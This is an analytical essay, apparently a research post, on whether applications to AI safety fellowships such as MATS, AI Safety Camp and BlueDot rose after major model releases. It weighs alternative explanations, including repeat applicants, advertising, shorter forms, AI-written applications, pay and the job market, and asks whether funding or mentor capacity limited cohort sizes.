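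| Until January 5, 2023 | BlueDot alignment course | – |
| Until January 25, 2023 | SPAR, first round | 96 |
| **March 14, 2023** | **GPT-4** | |
| Open by March 24, 2023 | ERA, summer 2023 | 631 |
| April 8 to May 7, 2023 | MATS, summer 2023 | 461 |
| Until June 25, 2023 | BlueDot governance course | – |
| October 20 to November 17, 2023 | MATS, winter 2023–24 | 429 |
| November 2023 | AI Safety Camp, ninth edition | 240 |
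| Until April 7, 2024 | MATS, summer 2024 | 1,184 |
| **September 12, 2024** | **o1-preview** | |
| September 11 to October 6, 2024 | MATS, winter 2024–25 | 878 |
| Until November 17, 2024 | AI Safety Camp, tenth edition | 418 |
| **January 20, 2025** | **DeepSeek R1** | |
| Until April 18, 2025 | MATS, summer 2025 | 1,454 |
| **August 7, 2025** | **GPT-5** | |
| Until October 2, 2025 | MATS, winter 2025–26 | 1,296 |
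| Until November 23, 2025 | AI Safety Camp, eleventh edition | – |
| Until November 30, 2025 | Pivotal, early 2026 | – |
| December 16, 2025 to January 18, 2026 | MATS, summer 2026 | 2,210 |
| **April 2026** | **Claude Mythos** | |
| May 12 to June 7, 2026 | MATS, autumn 2026 | – |
| August 18 to September 6, 2026 | MATS, winter 2027 | – |

Two of the application windows best placed to catch a quick reaction have no published count. One is BlueDot's in January 2023. A count to compare with the 450 would be the cleanest available test of ChatGPT's effect, because the course was much the same as the year before and, according to BlueDot Impact's *Who we are*, the organization relied entirely on word of mouth at the start of 2023. BlueDot admitted 800 or 900 people in 2023 across at least three courses, so the average course was no bigger than the one in 2022, for which BlueDot had made 342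 offers. That hints at no great surge, although a shortage of facilitators could have kept the courses small.

The other is the May 2026 MATS application window, which opened within about six weeks of the Claude Mythos announcement. In its analysis of past rounds, MATS expected at least as many applicants as the summer round's 2,210, which gives a rough prediction to test. But the new season and new research tracks would make even a count of 3,000 hard to interpret.

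### Before and after ChatGPT

AI Safety Camp is the only program with application counts from open rounds well before and well after ChatGPT. It had 229 applicants for the edition that began in January 2022, 219 for the next open edition, and 240 for the one after that, whose applicants applied in November 2023, a year after ChatGPT and eight months after GPT-4. Growth of 5% in two years doesn't indicate a surge, but it doesn't prove that interest was flat, because the camp had changed its format and MATS, which pays its participants, was drawing some of the same people.

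Applications can evidently rise sharply without a famous release, particularly in small, young programs. The camp's increase from 39 to 229 applicants and the unexpected rush for the introductory course in summer 2021 both came before ChatGPT.

At MATS the numbers look very different. SERI had opened the summer 2022 round by late April, and about 94 people applied. A year later there were 461 applicants, nearly five times as many. ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out between these two rounds. Applications for the winter 2022–23 round closed five weeks before ChatGPT's release, but the number of applicants is missing. If that round drew about 446 people, the higher of the two estimates given earlier, nearly all the growth came before ChatGPT, but if it drew about 176, most came afterwards. Applications to MATS could therefore still have risen quickly in response to ChatGPT, and the missing count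 could probably settle whether they did.

### After later releases

From 2024 onwards, each MATS round can be compared with the same season a year earlier. The table also shows the time between the most recent milestone and the deadline.

| MATS deadline | Most recent milestone | Days since the milestone | Applications | Growth on the same season a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 7, 2024 | GPT-4 | 390 | 1,184 | 2.57 times |
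| October 6, 2024 | o1-preview | 24 | 878 | 2.05 times |
| April 18, 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | 88 | 1,454 | 1.23 times |
| October 2, 2025 | GPT-5 | 56 | 1,296 | 1.48 times |
| January 18, 2026 | GPT-5 | 164 | 2,210 | 1.52 times |

If major releases caused quick surges in applications, growth should be highest in rounds that closed soon after one. Applications grew by an average factor of 1.55 in the three rounds that closed within three months after a major release, and by 1.98 in the other two. These figures don't support a quick surge, but five rounds are too few to show that releases discourage applicants.

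MATS applications doubled from the previous winter in the October round, after o1-preview came out, so this round looks like the best candidate for a rise linked to a release. But MATS had already recorded faster growth in April, five months before o1-preview, and the October pool was 26% smaller than the April one. Applicants also had only 24 days to react to the model before the deadline, and Neel Nanda's stream closed even sooner. Applications for the next AI Safety Camp rose by 74%. Its deadline was November 17 (AI Safety Camp, 2024), more than nine weeks after o1-preview, so applicants had more time to react. But the camp's previous count was a year old, so the rise could have happened at any point in between.

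The slowest application growth in the table followed the release of DeepSeek R1. After GPT-5's release, applications to the MATS round that closed on October 2, 2025 grew by 48%, somewhat below the 70% a year that Kidd had reported that September.

Applications to MATS rose by 52% in the round that closed in January 2026, the largest increase since 2024. GPT-5 had come out five months earlier, but MATS (2026) also told applicants that it had shortened the form that year. Correcting for people who would have given up under the old process lowers the count to about 1,410, 3% below the year before, so interest may not have risen.

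### The rise of early 2024

The largest measured rise in applications to MATS, from 461 to 1,184, seems to have happened late in the year between those two rounds. In November 2023, MATS and AI Safety Camp each received about as many applications as in their previous open rounds. In April 2024, MATS received nearly three times as many as in November, and in November 2024, AI Safety Camp received 74% more than a year earlier. If one change caused both rises, it probably came in the winter of 2023–24, a year or more after ChatGPT's release.

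ChatGPT or GPT-4 could plausibly have raised applications after a delay, because few people can apply to MATS on impulse. In its call for that winter's cohort, MATS (2023) generally expected accepted applicants to have finished BlueDot's alignment course, or something similar, before they arrived. The ideal applicant for the previous round also had research experience, generally at postgraduate level. BlueDot's course had eight weeks of reading and a four-week project. Someone alarmed by ChatGPT could take it from February to April 2023 and apply to MATS by May 7. BlueDot then launched a course only every four or five months, so someone alarmed by GPT-4 had to wait for a later one, but could probably have finished it by November.

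Time spent on the course would therefore explain a rise by November 2023 better than a rise the following April, although people who also needed to gain research experience might have waited longer. It is unclear whether the 429 applications in November 2023 were a rise, because the previous winter's count is missing. They would be a large increase if that count was 176, but a slight fall if it was 446.

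If the assumed delay can vary enough, a delayed response can explain almost any rise in applications, because every MATS deadline since ChatGPT has fallen within 13 months of a milestone. The choice of milestones is also flexible. Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, a month before the MATS deadline. Adding it to the list now would supply a recent cause for the rise, but it would also mean choosing a milestone to fit a rise already observed.

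Steady growth fits the counts about as well. If applications had grown by the same factor every year from summer 2023 to summer 2026, MATS would have received 777 for summer 2024 and 1,311 for summer 2025. The actual counts were 52% and 11% higher. The 52% gap is large, but a change in who counted as an applicant could produce it.

People at MATS tend to describe the growth as a yearly rate, as Kidd did on Cognitive Revolution. *AI safety undervalues founders*, an essay by someone who helped MATS expand, gives a factor of 1.8 per year. But these figures don't show that the growth was steady, because a yearly average hides any jump.

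Applicants may also have been responding to something other than a release. On November 17, 2023, the day the winter window closed, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, which kept the company in the news for days. MATS also doubled its mentors from 20 to 40 for the summer 2024 cohort, so more people could find a research area that suited them. Either could have contributed to the rise, and their effects can't be separated from a late reaction to ChatGPT using the application counts.

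### How large would a jump have to be?

The ordinary variation between MATS cohorts gives a rough idea of what the counts could reveal. The five growth factors in the table above range from 1.23 to 2.57. Their geometric mean is 1.71, which is the factor that would produce the same overall growth if all five were equal. The standard deviation, worked out on logarithms because growth multiplies, corresponds to a factor of 1.34. A common rule of thumb treats a result as unusual if it lies more than two standard deviations from the mean:

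upper limit = 1.71 × 1.34 × 1.34 = 3.07

lower limit = 1.71 ÷ 1.34 ÷ 1.34 = 0.95

So if 1,000 people apply one summer, the trend would put the next summer's number at 1,710, and anything from 950 to 3,070 would look ordinary. A release could add 1,000 applicants, raising the total to 2,710, and the count would still be within that range. To push the count above the range, a release would have to add about 80% to the expected number.

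Even that is optimistic, because five growth factors are a poor basis for estimating either the mean or the normal variation. The standard correction for so small a sample raises the required effect from 1.8 to about 2.4 times the expected count, so applications would have to grow more than fourfold in a year. (The factors also overlap, since one round's count appears in two of them, so the calculation is approximate.)

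The only MATS rise that might pass this test is the one from about 94 to 461 applicants, which spans ChatGPT's release. It passes narrowly, since the limit is a factor of 4.2 and the rise would fall short if 111 or more people had applied in 2022. That number would have been about 112 if six of the people MATS accepted that summer had dropped out. Applications to such a young program may also grow unusually fast simply because more people have heard of it.

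The result also depends on which years count as normal. The three most recent growth factors, 1.23, 1.48 and 1.52, are close together, and the two-standard-deviation rule gives them a normal range of about 1.1 to 1.8. Growth in both 2024 rounds was above that range. But the earlier correction for unfinished applications reduces the summer 2024 factor from 2.57 to about 1.6, which is within the range.

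Small inconsistencies in the counts hardly matter by comparison. Kidd's *AI Safety Fieldbuilding* reports 1,221 applications for summer 2024, while the later MATS analysis reports 1,184 completed applications, 3% fewer.

### Records that could date a jump

Daily or monthly records would reveal much smaller effects, and some programs must have them. MATS has long had an interest form that takes about a minute to fill in. If the form was open between application windows and MATS kept the submission dates, they would show whether interest rose in the week after ChatGPT or GPT-4. By the end of 2023, BlueDot could launch a course every month, which would provide 12 counts a year. These rounds began too late to capture the reaction to ChatGPT and coincided with BlueDot's first marketing, but they could still help measure reactions to later milestones. Neither organization seems to have published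 these counts.

Booking records can link a rise in interest to a specific cause. *Learnings from a viral LinkedIn post* describes the response to an appeal to laid-off workers, posted on May 22, 2026 by a former Google employee who builds up the effective altruism community in San Francisco. The post led 27 people to book calls in the next 24 hours. The author then took the booking calendar down, and 13 people filled in a form instead. The MATS autumn application window was open that day, weeks after the Claude Mythos announcement. If some of the callers applied to MATS, an event study based on the total for that window would attribute their applications to Mythos rather than to the post.

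Requests for career advice might be the next best source. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that helps people find careers with a large social impact, advises many people who are considering AI safety. It reports receiving more than 2,000 applications for advice in 2021. Its two-year review, 80,000 Hours (2023), reports that it held three times as many one-on-one calls in 2022 as in 2020, and that clicks on its job board also tripled. ChatGPT came out only a month before that period ended, so it can't have caused much of this growth. More advisers and more marketing are more likely causes. The organization had planned to double its advising team, and by May 2022, a few months after hiring someone to work on outreach full time, it was on track to quadruple the yearly growth in its subscribers.

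The following year should have been a better test of the effect of releases. 80,000 Hours' *What our research has found about AI* (2023) observed soon after GPT-4 that everyone was suddenly talking about AI and that major media had begun to take its concerns seriously. Yet in fundraising material covering 2023, 80,000 Hours listed diminishing returns from outreach to potential advice applicants as a challenge. This is the closest thing to an organizer reporting no jump. Unprompted applications could have risen even as outreach became harder, but an organization swamped with new applicants would be less likely to worry about finding them. The 80,000 Hours job board did keep growing each quarter.

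Applications therefore do not necessarily rise and fall with public attention. 80,000 Hours reports that a video on AI 2027, a forecast of rapid AI progress, drew nearly two million views in its first week. If one viewer in a thousand had applied to MATS, the program would have received nearly 2,000 more applications, which is more than it received in total in any round before 2026.

Other organizers say little about releases. When BlueDot compared the start and end of 2023, it described its new website, courses and software but didn't mention a wave of applicants after GPT-4. Kidd suggested on the podcast that BlueDot's applications were growing much faster than those of MATS because of BlueDot's advertising and marketing. He was speaking about another organization, but he didn't attribute the growth at MATS to a release either.

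The clearest testimony for an effect comes from Kairos, which reports that many people name Claude Mythos or the Hugging Face incident as what triggered their interest. These self-reports are more direct evidence than a coincidence of dates, but Kairos doesn't say how many people gave these answers or how many would have become interested anyway. Someone who had been reading about AI risk for two years may remember Mythos as the trigger because it was the last thing to happen before they acted. Programs could distinguish such people from those who were newly interested by asking applicants when they first considered working on AI safety and what made them apply now.

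## What else could make application counts rise?

MATS asked everyone who applied for summer 2026 whether they had applied to an earlier cohort, and 569 of about 2,200 said yes. That leaves about 1,630 first-time applicants, compared with 461 applicants in total for summer 2023. By these counts, the number of first-time applicants grew by at least a factor of 3.5, since some of the 461 had probably applied before too. Repeat applications therefore account for only part of the rise. Wider advertising, a shorter application form, AI writing tools, pay and the job market could account for some of the rest.

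### Repeat applications

Repeat applicants can raise the count even if the number of new applicants stays the same. Suppose 1,000 new people apply to every round of a fellowship, 50 people get in, and a tenth of everyone rejected so far applies again each time. The first round gets 1,000 applications. The second gets 1,095, because 95 of the 950 rejected people return. The third gets 1,190, and the fifth gets 1,380. In practice the rise would level off as people gave up or found jobs.

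MATS turned down roughly 5,200 applications between summer 2023 and winter 2025–26, so one person returned in summer 2026 for about every nine earlier rejections. MATS's move to three cohorts a year gives rejected applicants more chances to reapply, so the share of repeat applicants may rise. Total applications per year will then overstate the number of people applying even more. Leaving repeat applicants out altogether would still be a mistake, because they do better than newcomers.

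A surge of new applicants can inflate later counts, as happened at US medical schools. AAMC's *2025 Fall Applicant, Matriculant, and Enrollment Data Tables* (2025) record a 21% rise in first-time applicants for 2021–22 and a 17% fall the following year. First-time applicants then numbered 38,721, 141 more than before the surge. But total applicants were still 2,159 above their pre-surge level, because about 2,000 more people were reapplying. The totals alone would have suggested that some of the new interest had lasted.

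MATS could check for the same effect by publishing the number of first-time applicants for each round. Its form asks only whether someone has applied before, and MATS suggests also recording which cohort they applied to.

### Advertising

A program can receive more applications simply because more people have heard of it:

applications = interested people × share who know about the program × share of those who apply

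If a program reaches 20% of interested people one year and 40% the next, its applications double, even though interest hasn't changed.

In early 2023, MATS advertised mainly by word of mouth, on AI safety forums and chat groups, and on specialist job boards. For that summer's cohort, it added a Twitter post and a mention on Rob Miles's YouTube and TikTok channels about AI safety. *How MATS addresses mass movement building concerns* reports that MATS expected somewhat weaker applicants on average as a result, but had "yet to see a massive influx" from the post and the videos. Applications were still open, so many more could have arrived later.

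MATS also asked people who filled in its interest form that summer how they had heard about the program, and 381 answered. It concluded that its participants generally came from the AI safety and effective altruism communities. The answers are better evidence of whom MATS was reaching than of who the 461 applicants were, but they suggest that most of the summer 2023 applicants came from a small community that already knew about the subject. If MATS later reached more people outside that community, interest would appear to grow faster than it actually did.

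By its summer 2026 cohort, MATS was advertising more widely. It sponsored the Cognitive Revolution podcast to publicize that cohort, and shortly before the deadline the host, Nathan Labenz, published a long interview with Kidd and encouraged listeners to apply. Labenz, who has donated to MATS, said the interview was not part of the sponsorship. MATS also sent a reminder to a mailing list for language researchers. For the next cohort, it sent *Apply by Jun. 7* (2026) to a list for discrete mathematicians, most of whom had probably not seen a Rob Miles video.

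The podcast gave listeners a dedicated web address, and the link in the language researchers' email recorded where visitors came from, so MATS could estimate how many applicants each brought in. Without such figures, advertising is the hardest of the other possible causes to put a limit on.

Advertising could have a large effect on application counts because it costs little compared with funding more places. BlueDot spent £76 on LinkedIn advertising for each application to its 2024 course. At that price, 1,000 extra applications would cost £76,000, roughly what MATS spends on stipends and computing for two or three fellows. Applications to a full-time fellowship would probably cost more to attract, but a program can still enlarge its applicant pool much more easily than its cohort.

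### Shorter forms and more mentors

MATS once deliberately made its application demanding, and utilistrutil and colleagues accepted that this discouraged some promising people from applying. For winter 2023–24, MATS warned that the form was longer than it first seemed, because each mentor's questions appeared only after an applicant selected that mentor. In *My experience applying to MATS 6.0*, one successful applicant to the summer 2024 cohort reported tracking 31 hours on the whole process, though most people probably spent less.

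MATS also used the shorter form it introduced for summer 2026 as a selling point, telling the language researchers, "It only takes 1-2 hours to apply!"

The time saved matters most to people who doubt their chances. If an hour is worth $30, a ten-hour application costs $300 and a 90-minute one costs $45. For someone who expects a 5% chance of success, the longer application is worthwhile only if they value the place at least $6,000 more than their next-best option. For the shorter one, the threshold is $900. Later stages still take many hours, but applicants put in those hours only if they pass the first stage.

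MATS also deliberately over-recruited in the first stage of its summer 2026 admissions process, according to its own analysis, and used a later score to cut the pool to a size that mentors could review. Part of the record application count therefore came from the new admissions process.

The earlier correction for unfinished applications gives a rough estimate of the shorter form's effect. If newcomers had finished the old process at the summer 2025 rate of about 64%, the 1,630 newcomers of summer 2026 would have numbered about 1,040. That is still more than twice the whole pool of summer 2023, so repeat applications and the shorter form together don't explain all the growth. The estimate may be too high, because it assumes that newcomers are as persistent as people who have applied before.

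MATS applicants also had more mentors to choose from, with 15 in summer 2023 and a planned 100 in summer 2026. People who wanted to work on AI policy had little reason to apply when almost all the mentors did technical research. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* still listed support for governance mentors as a future change. In summer 2026, 445 applicants chose the policy and strategy track and 373 chose technical governance, with some choosing both.

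Of the 2,203 people who applied that summer, 520 did not choose the main track, which covers experimental research on AI systems. Some of the 520 wanted to do theoretical work, which earlier cohorts had also offered, so the new tracks were the deciding factor for fewer than 520 people. Many of those people may have been interested in AI safety for years. Hiring more kinds of mentor can therefore raise application counts by attracting people who were already interested in the field.

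Having more mentors may also make people think they are more likely to get in. MATS's *Does applying to more streams improve an applicant's chances?* says that people at the mentor stage apply to as few as one or two streams or to more than 20. Someone put off by the odds with one famous mentor might apply if they could also try 20 others.

### AI-written applications

Applicants can now also have AI write their answers. MATS checked its summer 2026 applications with Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. MATS's *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?* reports that 772 (37%) of the 2,104 applicants with enough text to check had at least one answer that Pangram flagged as AI-generated. The share ranged from 7% for one writing sample to 51% for one technical governance question.

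Pangram makes mistakes, and MATS warns that it may flag people who wrote their own answers and used ChatGPT or Grammarly to correct their English. About half of MATS fellows come from outside the US, so this could affect many applicants.

On the question that most people answered, mentors ranked 5.1% of applicants whose answer Pangram flagged as AI-written, compared with 9.7% of those whose answer looked human. But the AI score only weakly predicted which applicants mentors ranked. A randomly chosen ranked applicant would have a lower score than a randomly chosen unranked one about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Reviewers may have marked down text that looked AI-written, or weaker applicants may have relied on AI more, but we can't tell which from these figures.

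They also don't measure how many people applied only because AI made it easier. At the extreme, removing all 772 would leave about 1,430 applicants, slightly fewer than in summer 2025. But many of the 772 would surely have written their own answers if they had to, and the 2025 pool probably contained AI-written applications too. To measure the effect, MATS would need to run its older applications through the same detector and check whether the flagged share had risen.

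MATS's overview of its admissions analyses recommends a clearer policy on AI use, partly to discourage it. If that works, applications could fall in a later round even if interest in AI safety stays the same.

### Stipends

Pay is easier to rule out as a cause of the growth up to summer 2026. MATS participants received $40 an hour in summer 2023 and $30 an hour the following winter. The table converts later stipends to hourly rates, assuming a 40-hour week and, as MATS did in 2023, a four-week month. Dashes mark missing data.

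| Cohort | Stipend per hour | Applications |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | $40 | 461 |
| Winter 2023–24 | $30 | 429 |
| Summer 2026 | About $31 | 2,210 |
| Autumn 2026 | About $31 | – |
| Winter 2027 | $40 | – |

MATS cut its stipend in 2023 after a survey asked former participants what pay they would have accepted. The average answer was $13.50 an hour, and 35% would have taken part for nothing. The new rate would have been enough for 85% of them, and it let MATS admit about 18 more people for the same money. Rocket and colleagues acknowledge that the survey could not include people who hadn't joined because the stipend was too low. They had heard of one person who would have applied if the pay had been higher.

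Applications fell by 7% after the cut, but they fell by more in each of the next two winters, so lower pay had no visible effect. Between that winter and summer 2026, applications grew fivefold, although the hourly rate barely changed and the stipend probably lost value after inflation.

Pay could matter more from now on. For winter 2027, MATS offers housing, meals, travel and $6,400 a month, which is 28% more than the autumn rate. If applications for that cohort are unusually high, the pay rise may be one reason.

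### The job market

Fellowships also become more attractive when people's other options get worse. In summer 2023, 41% of MATS participants said they might otherwise have worked at a technology company. The following winter, 21% named a technology company outside AI safety. When such companies hire fewer beginners, some people who would have worked there may apply to a fellowship instead. Losing a job can also prompt people to consider AI safety, as it did for the laid-off workers who booked career calls after a LinkedIn post in May 2026.

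If a shortage of junior jobs were driving the rise, recent graduates would probably make up a growing share of applicants. Their share didn't grow between summer 2024 and winter 2025–26, and the number of applicants at bachelor's level fell to about 450. In summer 2026 that number was at least 770, according to the shares that MATS published, but the whole pool also grew by about 70%. A weak job market could still have affected experienced workers, whom these figures don't identify.

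Well-paid jobs at AI companies may attract applicants too. Kidd told Cognitive Revolution that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling in size every year and that FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, was doubling. He also said that many people retrain and then can't get hired, because employers want research experience, published work and references from people they trust. A place at MATS can provide all of these. Applications could therefore rise because more people are trying and failing to get jobs in AI safety, even if no more people are entering the field.

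Some of these applicants may want the job more than they want to reduce AI risk. Discussing its winter 2023–24 cohort, MATS acknowledged that money and status might be among the reasons participants were interested in leading AI companies, but noted that mentors had rated the median participant's commitment to reducing AI risk at 8 out of 10. The mentors had chosen these participants, so the rating is weak evidence about the hundreds of applicants they rejected.

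Higher salaries at AI companies can also reduce applications, so their net effect on the count could go either way. In 2023, MATS grants were well below what its typical participant could earn in an industry internship, and MATS considered this useful for deterring people who were not motivated by safety. As AI companies pay more, a strong engineer who can already get hired has less reason to spend three months on a stipend.

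### Growth outside AI safety

Comparing applications with those in another field can help account for causes that affect many programs at once. The EU's Marie Skłodowska-Curie postdoctoral fellowships pay researchers with a PhD to work in another country, mostly in Europe, and are not specifically about AI. They received 17,066 proposals in 2025, 64.6% more than the 10,360 in 2024, according to the European Commission's *MSCA Postdoctoral Fellowships 2025 receives record number of 17,066 proposals* (2025). In 2026 the number rose by another 26.7% to 21,627, the most for any EU research call in 40 years, according to the Commission's *MSCA Postdoctoral Fellowships 2026 receives record number of 21,627 applications* (2026).

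Applications to the EU scheme grew by a factor of 2.09 in two years. The table applies this growth to MATS. The summer 2026 cohort appears twice because its January 2026 deadline fell between the EU's 2025 and 2026 calls.

| MATS cohorts | EU calls used | EU growth | MATS applications at the EU rate | Actual MATS applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2024–25 to winter 2025–26 | 2024 to 2025 | 1.65 times | 1,446 | 1,296 |
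| Summer 2024 to summer 2026 | 2024 to 2025 | 1.65 times | 1,950 | 2,210 |
| Summer 2024 to summer 2026 | 2024 to 2026 | 2.09 times | 2,472 | 2,210 |

MATS received 1,026 more applications for summer 2026 than for summer 2024. Growth at the EU scheme's rate up to 2025 would account for all but 260 of these, or about a quarter. Including the EU scheme's 2026 growth would account for all of them. With the corrected MATS count of about 1,410 for summer 2026, either growth rate would account for the whole increase. The comparison starts in 2024, so it cannot explain the earlier jump from 461 to 1,184 applications.

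This doesn't prove that AI had no effect, because EU applications had other reasons to grow. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that researchers were "choosing Europe". Agence Europe's *EU research grants attract a record 17,058 applications from scientists worldwide* (2025) attributes that year's increase to the Choose Europe for Science campaign. Science|Business' *Success rates for Marie Skłodowska-Curie Actions are set to dip below 10%* adds that cuts to US science funding and a crackdown on immigration probably made the campaign more persuasive, but says nobody can be sure of the cause.

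Those American policies could have raised or lowered the number of MATS applications. A researcher who lost a US grant might have applied to MATS as well as to the EU, while a foreign applicant might have been less willing to move to Berkeley.

The campaign is also unlikely to fully explain the rise in Europe. MSCA-GLOPOL's *European Commission Announces Submission Figures for MSCA Doctoral Networks 2026 Call* (2026) reports that applications for the EU's doctoral networks, in which groups of institutions apply together to train PhD students, rose by 20% to a record 1,939 in 2026. Times Higher Education's *MSCA reports 20 per cent jump in doctoral network applications* (2026) notes that other European research grants had already seen record applications. A general shortage of research money could be one reason. AI may also be making proposals quicker to write, which would raise applications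 at MATS too.

Weak applications can't account for most of the EU's 2025 total. The European Commission's *MSCA Seal of Excellence awarded to 9,847 outstanding postdoctoral researchers* (2026) reports that 9,847 applicants, 58% of everyone who applied, had excellent proposals that went unfunded for lack of money.

Comparing MATS with medical schools leads to nearly the opposite conclusion. The number of medical school applicants rose by only 4% between 2023–24 and 2025–26, according to AAMC. At that rate, MATS applications would have risen from 1,184 to about 1,230, leaving 95% of the recorded growth since summer 2024 unexplained. But medical applicants need years of preparation, so they can't respond quickly to a bad job market or an easier form. A machine learning fellowship with similar pay and no connection to safety would be a better comparison than either, since its applicants would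 have much the same skills, job options and writing tools as MATS applicants.

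## Was it money or mentors that limited the number of places?

Money seems to have limited the size of MATS cohorts in 2023. By late 2024, researchers were offering to supervise almost three times as many people as MATS planned to take. MATS still describes mentoring as the scarcest resource, which makes sense only if willing mentors are not interchangeable.

### Two shortages in one summer

In their review of the summer 2023 cohort, utilistrutil and colleagues write that MATS had to cap the number of participants because it was short of funds. They also write that mentor time was the main bottleneck and the reason MATS could not accept every good candidate.

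The way MATS shared out its places explains how both can be true. Each mentor stated the most people they would take. MATS then assigned the places it could pay for, within those caps, wherever its executives thought an extra place would do the most good. An experienced mentor might get four people before a newer one got any, but a newer mentor's first place could also come before a veteran's eighth. Written as a formula, with one term for each mentor:

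places = min(funded places, sum of min(mentor's cap, qualified applicants to that mentor))

Suppose a program has money for 60 people and has 20 mentors, ten famous and ten lesser-known, who will take four people each. The mentors can supervise 80 people, so money limits the total. But if 70 qualified people apply only to the famous mentors, those mentors take 40 and turn away 30 for lack of time. A grant for 20 more places would go to people who applied to the lesser-known mentors, not to any of those 30.

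The strongest sign that money limited the total number of places is that MATS cut stipends the following winter and used the savings to fund about 18 more people. It could admit them only because it had mentors for them.

Money can also make up for some of the time that mentors lack. In summer 2023, mentors often had only an hour or two a week to discuss research with their scholars. MATS employed five coaches to help with planning, productivity and careers, and 49 of the 60 scholars met one at least once. Those 49 averaged only 3.4 hours with a coach over the whole program, so the coaches supplemented the mentors but could hardly have replaced them.

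### How many people offered to mentor?

For winter 2024–25, MATS received applications from 87 prospective mentors, who expected to take 223 scholars in total. MATS planned for 80 scholars. For the next summer, 115 people applied to mentor. Kidd later told Jacob Haimes, who hosts the podcast Into AI Safety, that 275 people had applied to mentor a summer cohort, apparently the 2026 one, and that MATS had to reject about 80% of them.

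| Cohort | Applied to mentor | Mentors | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | – | 7 | 100% |
| Winter 2024–25 | 87 | 38 | 44% |
| Summer 2025 | 115 | 57 | – |
| Winter 2025–26 | – | – | 27% |
| Summer 2026 | 275 | 100 (planned) | About 20% |

The fall from 100% overstates the change. Few researchers could have been rejected in summer 2022, because Kidd chose most of the mentors himself, from people whose writing had influenced him or who worked in the same offices. The figures in the last row also don't match, since 20% of 275 is 55. Mentors who run a stream together may have applied together, or Kidd's percentage may have been rough. The table gives no share for summer 2025 because the same problem could affect it.

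Even so, the number of would-be mentors rose by a factor of 2.4 between the summers of 2025 and 2026, while recorded applications from fellows rose by a factor of 1.5.

### Would MATS have wanted them?

MATS recruited 12 advisers from AI companies' safety teams, research nonprofits, policy institutes and grantmakers to judge who was suitable to mentor in winter 2024–25. The advisers rated mentor applicants from 1 to 10, and most applicants were reviewed by at least four advisers. MATS generally accepted everyone with an average of 7 or more, plus some people between 5 and 7 who broadened the range of research.

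MATS chose those thresholds partly to end up with about 80 scholars, not only to exclude unsuitable people, so it would probably have lowered them if it had had more money. MATS has not published how many of the 87 scored above each threshold. The 223 places on offer are therefore an upper limit on mentor capacity, which may be well above the 80 places MATS planned for.

Kidd told Haimes in an interview that at least 100, and perhaps 150, of the mentors MATS turned away were good enough by its own standard, and that he had referred them to other programs over the previous two or three years. At the winter 2024–25 average of 2.6 scholars per mentor, they could have supervised 260 to 390 people. The rejections were spread over several cohorts, and some mentors probably applied more than once, so the surplus of suitable mentors in any one cohort was smaller. Even so, MATS could probably have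 found suitable mentors for a considerably larger program.

The last few places were harder to fill, though not for lack of money. Some accepted mentors took fewer scholars than MATS offered them. MATS gave other mentors more places and called people from its waiting list, but finished with 77 scholars, three fewer than planned, even though it had turned down more than half of the mentors who applied for that round.

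The surplus was also uneven across research areas:

| Research area | Applied to mentor | Accepted | Share accepted | Scholars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and control (supervising and restraining AI systems) | 18 | 11 | 61% | 24 |
| Evaluations (testing what AI systems can and will do) | 14 | 8 | 57% | 17 |
| Governance and strategy | 15 | 6 | 40% | 8 |
| AI agency (how goal-directed systems behave and interact) | 15 | 6 | 40% | 10 |
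| Interpretability | 24 | 7 | 29% | 18 |

MATS rejected 17 interpretability researchers as mentors, more than in any other area. Half of the advisers worked on interpretability, so they don't seem to have simply favored their own field. With a bigger budget, MATS might have expanded mainly in interpretability, where the most mentors were available, or it might have kept the balance between research areas and looked for mentors in the others.

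### What the collapse of FTX did to places

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11, 2022, 19 days before ChatGPT was released. *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI* reports that FTX had given or promised more than $530 million to over 70 AI-related organizations. But $500 million of that went to Anthropic, so about $30 million was at stake for the others.

Training programs depended more on FTX's charitable arm, the Future Fund, which had earmarked $30 million for AI safety. Its staff announced their resignation in *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned* (Beckstead, leopold and colleagues, 2022). By then the fund had committed about $160 million across all its causes. Many students on its grants dropped out of their courses because they feared having to repay the money, according to Cointelegraph's *FTX philanthropic donations have created a complex dilemma for recipients*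 (2023).

Kidd told Haimes that MATS never took FTX money, and its cohorts grew from 31 people before FTX collapsed to 58 afterward. Applications for the larger cohort had closed in October, and Open Philanthropy supported it with $1,538,000 in November, the month FTX went bankrupt. Kidd remembers getting funding for 60 people and being surprised at how quickly the program was growing.

FTX's collapse could still have slowed MATS's growth in 2023. Cohorts stayed at about 60 for three rounds, and MATS reported being short of funds in the second. Projects that had relied on the Future Fund presumably turned to the remaining funders and competed with MATS for their money. However, MATS didn't name FTX as a cause, so this is a guess. The collapse harmed AI Safety Camp directly, since the camp froze money and lost staff.

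A major source of money for new places disappeared just when ChatGPT might have attracted more applicants. Flat cohort sizes in 2023 are therefore not evidence that interest was flat.

### Did larger grants lead to larger cohorts?

MATS's main funder has been Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. The foundation Good Ventures pays for most of its grants. The table lists Open Philanthropy's main early awards to MATS and the cohorts they supported. The amounts may be incomplete, and MATS had other donors.

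| Award | Amount | Cohort supported | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | $1.54 million | Winter 2022–23 | 58 |
| By June 2023 | $1.67 million | Summer 2023 | 60 |
| November 2023 | $3.37 million | Winter 2023–24, possibly later ones too | 63 |
| June 2024 | $3.38 million | Summer 2024 and winter 2024–25 | About 90, then 77 |

The summer 2023 figure combines $1,240,840 from Open Philanthropy with $428,942 recorded in Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — SERI MATS 4.0* (2023). The first two cohorts each received about $27,000 per participant. Funding and the number of places barely changed between them, as one would expect if funding limited the number of places.

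The next awards were twice as large. Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — MATS (November 2023)* (2023) records $2,641,368, and Open Philanthropy lists another $732,631 for that winter. The winter cohort hardly grew, but its application window also closed in November 2023, so the money came too late to change much. The following cohort grew by over 40%, to about 90 people. Open Philanthropy's *MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* (2024) records a further $3,382,029 for that cohort and the next.

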